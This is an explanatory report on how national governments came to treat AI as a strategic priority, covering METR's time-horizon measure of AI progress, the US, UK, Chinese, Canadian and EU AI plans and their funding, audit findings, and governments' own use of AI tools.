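# Governments and AI: how states came to treat it as a strategic interest, and whether officials understand where it is heading

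## What would it mean for a government to understand where AI is heading?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs, proving theorems and filling in forms. The present debate centres on large models, which companies train on enormous quantities of text and other data. National governments have come to treat AI as a strategic interest, meaning that their economic growth, military security and independence from other states may depend on it. Many have a national AI strategy, a document that sets aims for AI and assigns money or tasks to reach them. Some also pursue sovereign AI, which means models, data or computing capacity that a state controls or can rely on without foreign permission.

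Every such plan contains a guess about the future, even if nobody wrote it down. A data centre takes years to build, and a school curriculum shapes people who will work for forty years. Observers disagree about how well officials guess. Some critics say officials expect far too little of AI, while others say they repeat company marketing. "Officials" here means anyone who makes or carries out public policy, whether elected politicians, political appointees, civil servants, or military and intelligence staff.

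When people say that a government "gets" AI, or that it doesn't, they may mean any of four things. A government is aware of AI if its members know that the technology matters. It promotes AI if it pays for research, chips or companies. It uses AI if its own staff work with it. Forecasting AI is a separate skill that requires a sound view of AI's trajectory, meaning how fast and how far its capabilities will grow over the coming years.

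A government can be aware of AI, promote it and use it without having any view of where it is heading. A labour ministry, for example, might have a minister who mentions AI in every speech, fund a research centre, and have clerks who draft letters with a chatbot. Suppose it then signs a ten-year retraining programme that teaches people to catch this chatbot's mistakes. If nobody there has asked how often the chatbot's successors will make those mistakes in year three, when the first trainees start work, the programme will turn out well only by luck.

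### The terms of the debate

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. Adoption is the use of AI by firms, public bodies or people, as distinct from what the technology can do. This distinction matters when judging officials, because a minister who correctly predicted that few hospitals would use AI by a certain year may still have been quite wrong about what the models could do by then.

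Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them at nearly all of these tasks. But definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company said in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, likely marked the onset of AGI. Others apply a stricter test. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard the group sets for employees. An official who announces that AGI is five years off, or already here, therefore tells the public very little without also defining the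 term.

### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of AI's trajectory comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are poor at tracking progress over many years because models quickly reach the top score and scores on different tests have no common unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human working time as the unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

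The measurement starts with a set of tasks, 170 in the original study, nearly all in software. The easiest, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

METR then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow person does not distort much. For 21 tasks without such timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

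Next the models tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so for each model they fitted a falling S-shaped curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the bracket is zero and the chance of success is therefore 50 per cent.

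The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Over those years it doubled roughly every seven months, and a January 2026 revision of the task set, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), left that long-run figure unchanged. By May 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the models, and METR warned in a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. It therefore added longer and harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate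 the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when it doubles every seven months.

A horizon of a working week refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works; models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chances vary from task to task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is also much shorter when higher reliability is required. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the best model of March 2025 managed 59-minute tasks half the time, but only 15-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time.

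The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters more as tasks get longer, since people are rarely timed on very long tasks, mostly because of the expense. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks at more than a million dollars. According to Faisal, most human times in METR's new set are estimates.

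Equal multiples on the chart also don't represent equal improvements in the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

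The more serious dispute is over what the tasks represent. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR compares its timings to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. On some of METR's repair jobs, outside contractors took five to eighteen times as long as the staff who maintained the code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from the chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

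A thirty-three-fold gap matters less if it stays constant. It equals about five doublings, or eighteen months at the present pace, so real work would trail the chart by a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on tidier ones. But their messy tasks came from METR's own collection, and Naam's comparison of growth covers only June to October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives some reason to take Naam's claim seriously, because the recent speed-up it documents is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train on the result.

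### What AI can do in late 2026

Frontier models now do research-level mathematics, write and repair large programs, find security holes, and operate a computer through its screen as a clerk would. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work, it scored 72.6 per cent, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. AI also speeds up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed most of the extra speed to AI. Models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI,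 its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the best models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". An official who understood AI at the end of 2026 would know that it can do advanced mathematics, but that the evidence does not yet show it can replace an office's staff.

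### Who in government sees what

Legislators rely mostly on public documents, hearings, lobbyists and material prepared by a small staff. Ministers and political appointees get briefings and can call the head of an AI company, who will have more recent information but also an interest in how they respond to it. Civil servants know the products their departments buy, which may be a generation or more behind the frontier. Intelligence and military staff may read classified reports that they cannot share with some of their colleagues. In countries where a public body tests new models before release, a few technical staff may know things about an upcoming model that no minister has heard yet.

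People who rely on public sources miss a lot. METR publishes horizons only for public models, and it tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. Each evaluation takes METR at least a week or two. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A legislator can therefore read METR's conclusions but has little means of checking them. Because public sources leave out so much, asking what "the government" knew about AI at some date is seldom useful without asking which official knew it and from what source.

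### What would count as understanding

Surveys can show whether officials think AI is important, but that is only awareness. Officials show that they understand where AI is heading when they state what they expect to happen, specifically enough for others to check and with a degree of uncertainty that fits the evidence. A usable statement specifies a capability, a date and a probability, whereas "AI will transform our economy" is so vague that no event could prove it wrong.

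Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made a forecast in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The old doubling rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra chose a middle estimate of 24 hours because the pace might have quickened, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after a new model had measured around 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed at more than 100. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is roughly 40 hours, which is about the upper end of the January range and far below the March guess. The newer tasks are harder than those Cotra had in mind, so the forecasts can be checked only roughly.

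Bolder forecasts can meet the same standard. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this, roughly, as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They admit that even the most aggressive of their August forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. Their prediction relies heavily on that one report, and outsiders cannot see most of the report's key evidence. Naam's figures also count against the prediction. It may well be wrong, but anyone will be able to check it by January 2028.

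An official who expects much slower progress can meet this standard just as well, and doesn't need to be a professional forecaster. The imaginary labour ministry could meet it in perhaps a page, stating which of the chatbot's mistakes will still be common in year three, how sure the ministry is, and what result from next year's models would make it redesign the course.

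## When and why did governments make AI a national priority, and what have they funded?

Governments paid for AI research for decades before any of them wrote a national plan for it. The plans began in October 2016, when the Obama White House published a strategy for federal research and a report on the future of AI, which forecast that general AI was at least decades away. Canada followed in March 2017 with C$125 million for research institutes and professorships in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the most ambitious of the early plans. It aimed for China to keep level with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs and lead in some areas by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a target for the size of China's core AI industry at each date, rising from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to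 a trillion in 2030.

In its coordinated plan of December 2018, the European Union asked member states to write their own strategies and aimed for €20 billion a year in public and private investment over the following decade. In February 2019 President Trump ordered federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, though the order provided no new money.

Most of these early plans treated AI as a science in which the country should be strong. Canada's policy relied on research capacity, institutes and talent, according to the trade site New Space Economy. China's goals went further, but they concerned its world rank and the size of its AI industry. Even a goal for 2030 did not commit Beijing to a view of what AI would be able to do by then, since a country can lead the world in a technology that has barely advanced.

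### From ChatGPT to the growth plans

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year several governments were acting on the dangers of AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The following month Britain held an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, a law that sets duties according to risk. Governments also continued to promote AI. In March 2024, for example, India approved about 10,370 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) for a five-year mission that aimed to provide at least 10,000 AI chips for the country's researchers and start-ups.

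The emphasis changed in 2025. On 13 January the UK government (2025) said it would take forward all 50 recommendations of a new AI plan, "in a marked move from the previous government's approach". A week later Trump, back in office, revoked Biden's order, and in February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that heavy regulation would paralyse the technology. The United States followed with a plan in July, China in August, and Canada in June 2026.

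Governments continued their AI safety work, often under the name of security. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and gave it £240 million in the 2025 spending review. The United States kept a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Britain also committed £2 billion to computing capacity, more than eight times what the institute got.

### What the main plans contain

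The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and compares it to the space race. The executive can carry out most of the plan's measures without Congress. Agencies are to repeal rules that slow AI down, speed up permits for data centres and power plants, offer federal land to builders, tighten export controls on chip-making equipment, and help American firms sell complete packages of chips, models and applications to allies. The plan has no overall budget and no target for how many firms should use AI. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the plan's key points as proposals focused on near-term action, though Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan to put some of them into force.

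Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on commission from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He divided the compute a country needs into three kinds. Sovereign compute is owned or directed by the state, so ministers can assign it to national priorities. Domestic compute is located in Britain but owned by companies, and international compute comes through agreements with friendly countries. Clifford expected sovereign compute to be the smallest share, and recommended expanding the state's AI Research Resource, a set of computers for researchers and start-ups, at least twentyfold by 2030. To attract privately owned compute, he proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get faster planning approval and power connections.

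China's "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025 is mainly about putting AI to use. It covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation (China Daily, *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors*, 2025). It calls for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 (translation by CSET, 2025). According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, the target rises to 90 per cent by 2030, and China is to have an AI-powered economy and society by 2035. A companion document on manufacturing, also translated by CSET, sets smaller targets that are easier to count, including 1,000 industrial agents, 100 industrial datasets and 500 typical uses. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats AI Plus as a continuation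 of the 2017 plan and its aim of leadership by 2030.

Canada's plan gives the most figures. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the government promises to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. By 2031, it promises to help create up to 250,000 jobs and to build a public supercomputer. It also promises every post-secondary student access to a trusted AI agent. The Canadian Press called the document "light on timelines and details" in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026). That is fair for many of the individual measures, which have a stated sum of money but no date.

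The EU has limited powers over its members' economies and works largely through shared funding and computers. It has given start-ups and researchers access to a network of public supercomputing sites called AI factories, and in 2025 it proposed up to five much larger "gigafactories" for training frontier models. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and now offers land, energy and state capital for one of the world's largest data-centre campuses, with American companies as its first tenants.

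| Plan | Public money | Private money announced | Measurable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2025 | No total in the plan | Up to $500 billion (Stargate, announced separately) | None for adoption |
| United Kingdom, January 2025 | £2 billion for compute; up to £500 million for British AI firms | £14 billion at launch; £28.2 billion in Growth Zones a year later | Twentyfold public compute by 2030 |
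| China, August 2025 | No total in the guideline | None in the guideline | Over 70% penetration of devices and agents by 2027 |
| Canada, June 2026 | Just under C$3 billion in itemised measures, plus over C$2 billion already committed to compute | "Tens of billions" for data centres, still under negotiation | 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 |
| European Union, 2025 | €50 billion | €150 billion | At least triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years |

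### Public money and announced money

The largest figures in AI policy are usually for private rather than government spending. Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate project at the White House in January 2025, but that was the amount OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and their partners said they intended to spend. The €200 billion the EU announced the next month consisted mostly of pledges from companies and investors.

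DSIT's progress report *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) credits five British Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. The government's own targeted funding is £5 million a zone, or £25 million in all, which is less than a thousandth of that investment. The state's full contribution is larger, because the zones also get planning reforms and some get cheaper electricity. But the £28.2 billion mainly measures what companies say they will build, and the department describes the next task as taking the zones "from designation to delivery". Some of the companies might have built in Britain anyway, and some may yet withdraw. Ministers also can't redirect the money to a hospital or a university if their priorities change.

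Canada's AI strategy itemises public spending that adds up to about C$2.9 billion. The main measures are C$700 million for small firms to buy computing time, C$500 million for regional adoption programmes, C$500 million for a fund that can take stakes in AI companies, and C$500 million of development-bank financing for firms that buy AI tools. The total may be C$200 million lower, because the strategy lists both a C$200 million health mission and two health-data projects at C$100 million each, which could well be the same money. The total excludes the large data centres, for which private partners have proposed 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030. The government was still finalising those agreements when it published the strategy.

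In the United States, public money for AI has come through ordinary agency programmes. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, lists $380 million from the National Science Foundation for a network of automated laboratories, about $50 million in retraining grants, and roughly $1.9 billion available for power line upgrades. These sums are large for the agencies but small compared with what AI companies spend. The government's more important contribution is making sites available, issuing permits and export licences, and setting grid rules.

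### Three reasons governments give

Economic growth is the most common argument for making AI a national priority. Clifford wrote that AI could be the British government's "single biggest lever" for achieving its aims. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) warns that Canada is among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale and cites a forecast that the world market will reach $4.8 trillion by 2033. The Canadian strategy aims to support a 3 per cent rise in GDP, which it equates to nearly C$200 billion. Three per cent of Canada's annual output of about C$3 trillion is under C$100 billion, so the larger figure presumably covers several years.

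A rise of 3 per cent is plausible and rather modest, but it depends on firms using AI, and most do not yet. The White House plan identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the current bottleneck. In Canada, 78 per cent of firms that don't use AI told the national statistics office that they saw no benefit in it for the goods or services they provide. The growth argument therefore supports training, advice and better applications more directly than it supports national data centres, because a bakery in Halifax can use a model that runs in Virginia. Clifford answered that data centres bring jobs and investment, and that the people and companies who will build later industries settle where there is computing power. That may be true of a few places, but it is less plausible for every country that has adopted the same plan.

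Security is Washington's main reason for making AI a priority. According to the American plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. This argument depends on the leader's advantage lasting, and other parts of the plan give reasons to doubt that it will. Its signatories expect foreign adversaries to soon have the dangerous capabilities that appear first in American models. They also want American companies to release more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Controls on chips may lengthen the lead, but the plan doesn't estimate how long the lead is or explain what the country could do with it. It also doesn't specify a finish line for AI, although the space race had a clear one.

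The security argument is stronger in a narrower form that doesn't depend on winning a race. Models that can find security flaws in software or help someone make a pathogen are dangerous whoever builds them, and a government without the expertise to test them will learn of the danger late. The American plan assigns that testing to CAISI and calls for hiring leading AI researchers into several agencies. It also acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, which makes AI hard to use in defence where lives are at stake.

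The countries in between mainly argue for independence from foreign suppliers. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that "AI could be weaponised against us" if Canada keeps depending on technology it does not own, as Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* reports. Carney launched the strategy on 4 June 2026. That same month, according to the Wilson Center, the Trump administration used export controls to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest AI system, after the company's partners had reported ways around its safeguards. The motive was security, but the restriction showed that Washington could cut off foreign access to a frontier model at short notice.

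The dependence is real, but it is unclear whether the plans will reduce it much. Canada's strategy cites an estimate that the country's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. The 850 megawatts under negotiation would cover less than a sixth of that, even if the partners finish on time, and nearly all the chips would still come from abroad. The Emirates have a similar problem, since their campus runs on American chips that need American export licences. A state can reasonably settle for less than full independence and keep a small reserve of compute under its own control for hospitals, defence and emergencies. This is close to what Clifford recommended, and it costs far less than full independence.

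Allies' aims also conflict. American officials want allies to build on American technology, and think that failing to supply it would drive them towards rivals. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to depend less on the dominant suppliers, most of which are American. If the American export programme succeeds, the alliance will have fewer customers.

### What governments have delivered

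In January 2026 DSIT reported that it had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions. This was the department's own assessment, and many of the actions involve publishing, assessing or setting up something, which it can do within a year even if nobody outside government notices a difference. It could not yet have completed others, such as the twentyfold expansion of public compute due in 2030, though it has made real progress on that. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened in July 2025, and the government said it would enlarge Cambridge's supercomputing capacity sixfold by spring 2026. On skills, the department counts more than a million AI courses delivered towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030, but the number of workers trained may be lower because one person can take several courses.

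The Wilson Center applied a stricter test to the American plan, crediting only what it could verify publicly. By 27 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan's publication, it judged 7 of the 103 recommendations complete, 54 partly carried out and 9 in progress. It could not verify the other 33, some of which may involve secret work. Comparing 7 in 103 with 38 in 50 would be unfair to Washington, since the scorers and standards differ. Agencies had done best where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and worst where the result depended on construction, Congress, companies or foreign governments.

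Energy and data centres show this most clearly. The Department of Energy had chosen four federal sites, two data-centre projects had entered the faster permit process, and regulators had ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. But the Wilson Center found no completed data centre, no delivered power and no measurable cut in waiting times that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed the general difficulty of building in America more than the administration. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its export programme but had not publicly named any package for support. The plan also proposed a market where small firms could buy computing time without long contracts, but no such market existed. However, a programme that lends researchers computing time had reached more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

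The broadest check so far is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices. National audit offices examine government spending on behalf of parliaments and the public. Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve of them, from Albania to Switzerland, compared their governments' preparations for AI. Israel's office led the work. The auditors chose nine topics by vote and wrote more than 92 questions about them, though some offices could not answer every question.

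Only six of the twelve countries had an approved strategy devoted to AI: Estonia, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Switzerland. (The audit's chart says 58 per cent, or seven countries, apparently counting Albania's unfinished draft.) Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia had included AI in wider digital strategies. Israel ran a separate programme without a full strategy, and Lithuania drafted a strategy in 2019 that its government never approved. A country apparently doesn't need a full strategy to be strong in AI, since Israel, like France and Switzerland, scored well on several of the international rankings the auditors compared.

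The auditors found that only five of the eleven governments that answered had a clearly defined AI budget. The others spread their AI spending across digital, research and departmental budgets, often mixed with EU funds, which made it hard to tell how much the country was spending or whether the money matched the strategy. About two-thirds of the governments that described outside funding relied on EU and other international programmes.

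Five governments broke down their AI spending, and computing usually took the largest share. One put 49 per cent into high-performance computing, while another classed 83 per cent of its spending as indirect support for AI linked to such machines. Supercomputers also model weather and molecules, so these totals overstate what governments spend on AI itself. When the auditors asked what was holding AI back in the public sector, eleven of the twelve countries named a shortage of people and skills, and eight named infrastructure. The most visible spending was therefore going to the second most common problem. Computers are easier to acquire than skilled workers, but the auditors found that countries that invested heavily in infrastructure without also developing business and research saw little effect. This finding rests on comparing rankings in a small group of countries, so it is suggestive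 at most.

The audit also found that every participating country relied on outside companies for part of its government cloud computing, even those with a national cloud. Most were developing tools for their own languages, usually with outside suppliers doing some or all of the work. The auditors did not object to this, but asked governments to record who is responsible for maintenance, security and updates, and to watch for overdependence on a single supplier.

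### What the plans assume about future AI

Of the main plans, Clifford's is the most open about its assumptions. Clifford admitted that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but judged that experts on balance expected rapid progress to continue. He called investment an "asymmetric bet" because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. He argued that if progress slows, Britain still gains from using today's models and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continues, only countries with a stake in advanced AI will have some say in how it develops.

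This is a sensible argument for doing something, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do or how much to spend. It would have justified £200 million as readily as £2 billion. It also assumes the same investments would be useful in both futures, which is doubtful for some of them. Clifford wanted Britain to train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030. That is a good plan if AI progresses slowly. But if AI takes over much of the work of building AI, as has begun to happen inside Anthropic, many of those people will need skills their courses didn't teach.

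The government's target of a twentyfold increase in public computing power over five years means growth of about 80 per cent a year. In the early 2020s, companies increased the computing power behind their largest models roughly four- to fivefold a year, which amounts to a twentyfold increase in about two years. Clifford said that Britain would have to "run to stand still", but on these figures its public computers would fall further behind the frontier even if the government met its target. They could still be very useful to universities, since most research needs far less computing power than frontier models do. Any British influence over frontier AI would have to come from the country's companies or its testing institute.

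The American plan predicts, without evidence or conditions, that AI will help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it". It also tells the Labor Department to pay for the rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI. It expects AI to need far more electricity than the country now generates, and says that the most powerful systems may create new national security risks in the near future. These views presumably reflect an expectation of strong and rapid progress, but the plan never says what AI will be able to do, or by when.

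China's guideline leaves the question open in another way. The South China Morning Post commentary notes that it stops short of pursuing AGI. Officials in Beijing may think AGI is far off, or they may think that spreading today's AI through the economy is worthwhile whatever comes next. The targets fit either view, and they are also vague. The sentence that sets the 70 per cent target doesn't specify what it is a percentage of, so a phone with a built-in assistant might count towards it as much as an agent that runs a warehouse.

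Canada's 60 per cent target has a similar weakness. New Space Economy points out that it could become a shallow measure if firms use AI somewhere in the business without producing more. The definition may also shift, because the starting figure of 12 per cent counts firms that used AI to produce goods or services, while one version of the target refers to firms that "will have adopted AI tools". Nearly half of small-business owners have already experimented with such tools. Canada may therefore be most of the way to the target on the looser definition, but on the stricter one it has to gain more than five percentage points a year, about twice the rise that firms were planning for the year to mid-2026. Both definitions count a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has handed its accounts department to AI, so the government could meet its target in 2034 without knowing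 which kind of use it was preparing for.

The Canadian government admits that "AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate", and it promises to review the plan as the technology changes. But it does not say what advance in AI would make it change the plan. The European auditors did not ask their own governments about this either. None of their nine topics covered AI's future capabilities, although they recommended forecasting how much computing power the public sector will need.

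None of these plans contains a forecast that gives a capability, a date and a probability. The American plan comes closest, as it calls for a new research hub at the Labor Department to carry out "scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels".

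## How far do governments use AI themselves?

Officials who don't write forecasts might still learn where AI is heading by using it. According to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed use AI in at least one area of government. A single system in one ministry is enough for a country to be counted. The OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies, and Germany and the United States did not take part in the survey. Thirty-one countries use AI for internal processes and 27 for public services, but only 13 use it for policymaking and 12 for oversight, such as checking contracts for fraud. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, so the figures are probably higher now.

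### What American agencies report

The United States has the most detailed public record. Federal law requires its civilian agencies to list every year their AI "use cases", meaning each purpose for which they use AI or plan to. Three administrations have kept up the practice. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares the lists from 2023 to 2025. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, looks more closely at eleven agencies. Generative AI is the kind that produces text, images or code.

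| Year | All use cases | Use cases at GAO's eleven agencies | Generative AI at those eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 700 | 571 | 32 |
| 2024 | about 2,100 | 1,110 | 282 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | no figure | no figure |

The 2024 total is uncertain. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 1,757 use cases, which would make the 2025 rise 105 per cent rather than 69 per cent. The 1,757 figure may come from an earlier edition of the list.

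Some of the growth reflects a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in a year, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. It had started to list research projects. Without NASA, the government's total still rose by about half. But the total includes projects that agencies have not started to use and others they have abandoned (about 9 per cent). Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of the entries with a known status were pilots or at an earlier stage.

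Counting use cases also ignores how widely each one is used. A chatbot that serves 100,000 people counts once, as does a program that one laboratory runs once a week. The lists are a better guide to what agencies do with AI than to how much they use it. More than half of the Social Security Administration's entries concern benefits and other services to the public, more than half of the Justice Department's concern law enforcement, and nearly half of the Department of Veterans Affairs' concern health care. Two tools at the health department search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

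Agencies must give extra information about "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for a decision that affects people. But for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in operation in 2025, agencies left out some of the required details about how they manage the risk. The definition also lets an agency avoid the requirement by saying that a human made the decision and the AI only informed it. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including software that sorts threats for FBI field offices.

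### Chatbots for the staff

Most officials who use AI at work probably do so through a chatbot. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, told a conference in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given one to at least 10,000 employees. Agencies that don't want to buy their own can use USAi, a free government platform where staff can also test and compare models, according to GovCIO's *One Year Later*.

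The Pentagon has moved fastest. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website where soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models. About 80,000 of its people had used generative AI before then. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had tried the site, and that about half a million used AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, reports a higher figure from another official. A site can't have more users in one week than it has had in total, so the two officials must have counted differently or used different dates. The more useful figure is the half million who used AI nearly every day, about one in six of the department's personnel.

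Users of the Pentagon's AI platform write job descriptions, reports to Congress and similar paperwork with it, and by April they had built 100,000 agents to help with their jobs. The quality of this work is largely unknown, because the Pentagon had published no error rates or assessments of the results, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

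### Does it save time?

Half of the countries in the OECD survey said that evidence of potential efficiency or savings guides their decisions to adopt AI, yet only 10 of the 36 reported measuring the impact of any AI use case, financial or otherwise. A ministry may rely on evidence from another country or a supplier, but the OECD asks whether some governments are simply responding to expectations and pressure. Only 14 countries require a risk assessment before a system goes into use, and 11 audit systems afterwards.

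Britain is one of the exceptions. Two of its evaluations can usefully be compared because both covered Microsoft 365 Copilot in the last three months of 2024. Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants in many departments and asked them how much time it saved, and their average answer was 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 per cent of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes, or more than two working weeks over a year.

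The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation with 1,000 Copilot licences, most of which went to volunteers. It also asked people to record the time they saved, but it watched some of them work as well and compared them with colleagues who did the same tasks without Copilot. The Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They made slides faster, but the slides were worse. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, even though people had recorded time savings for data analysis in their diaries, which shows that users' reports can contradict their measured performance. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. However, measuring productivity was not its main aim and the observed comparisons were small, so the evaluation does not prove that Copilot was useless.

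Someone who reports saving 26 minutes is comparing their actual day with an imagined day without the tool, and people are bad at this. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had actually made them 19 per cent slower. Programming tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

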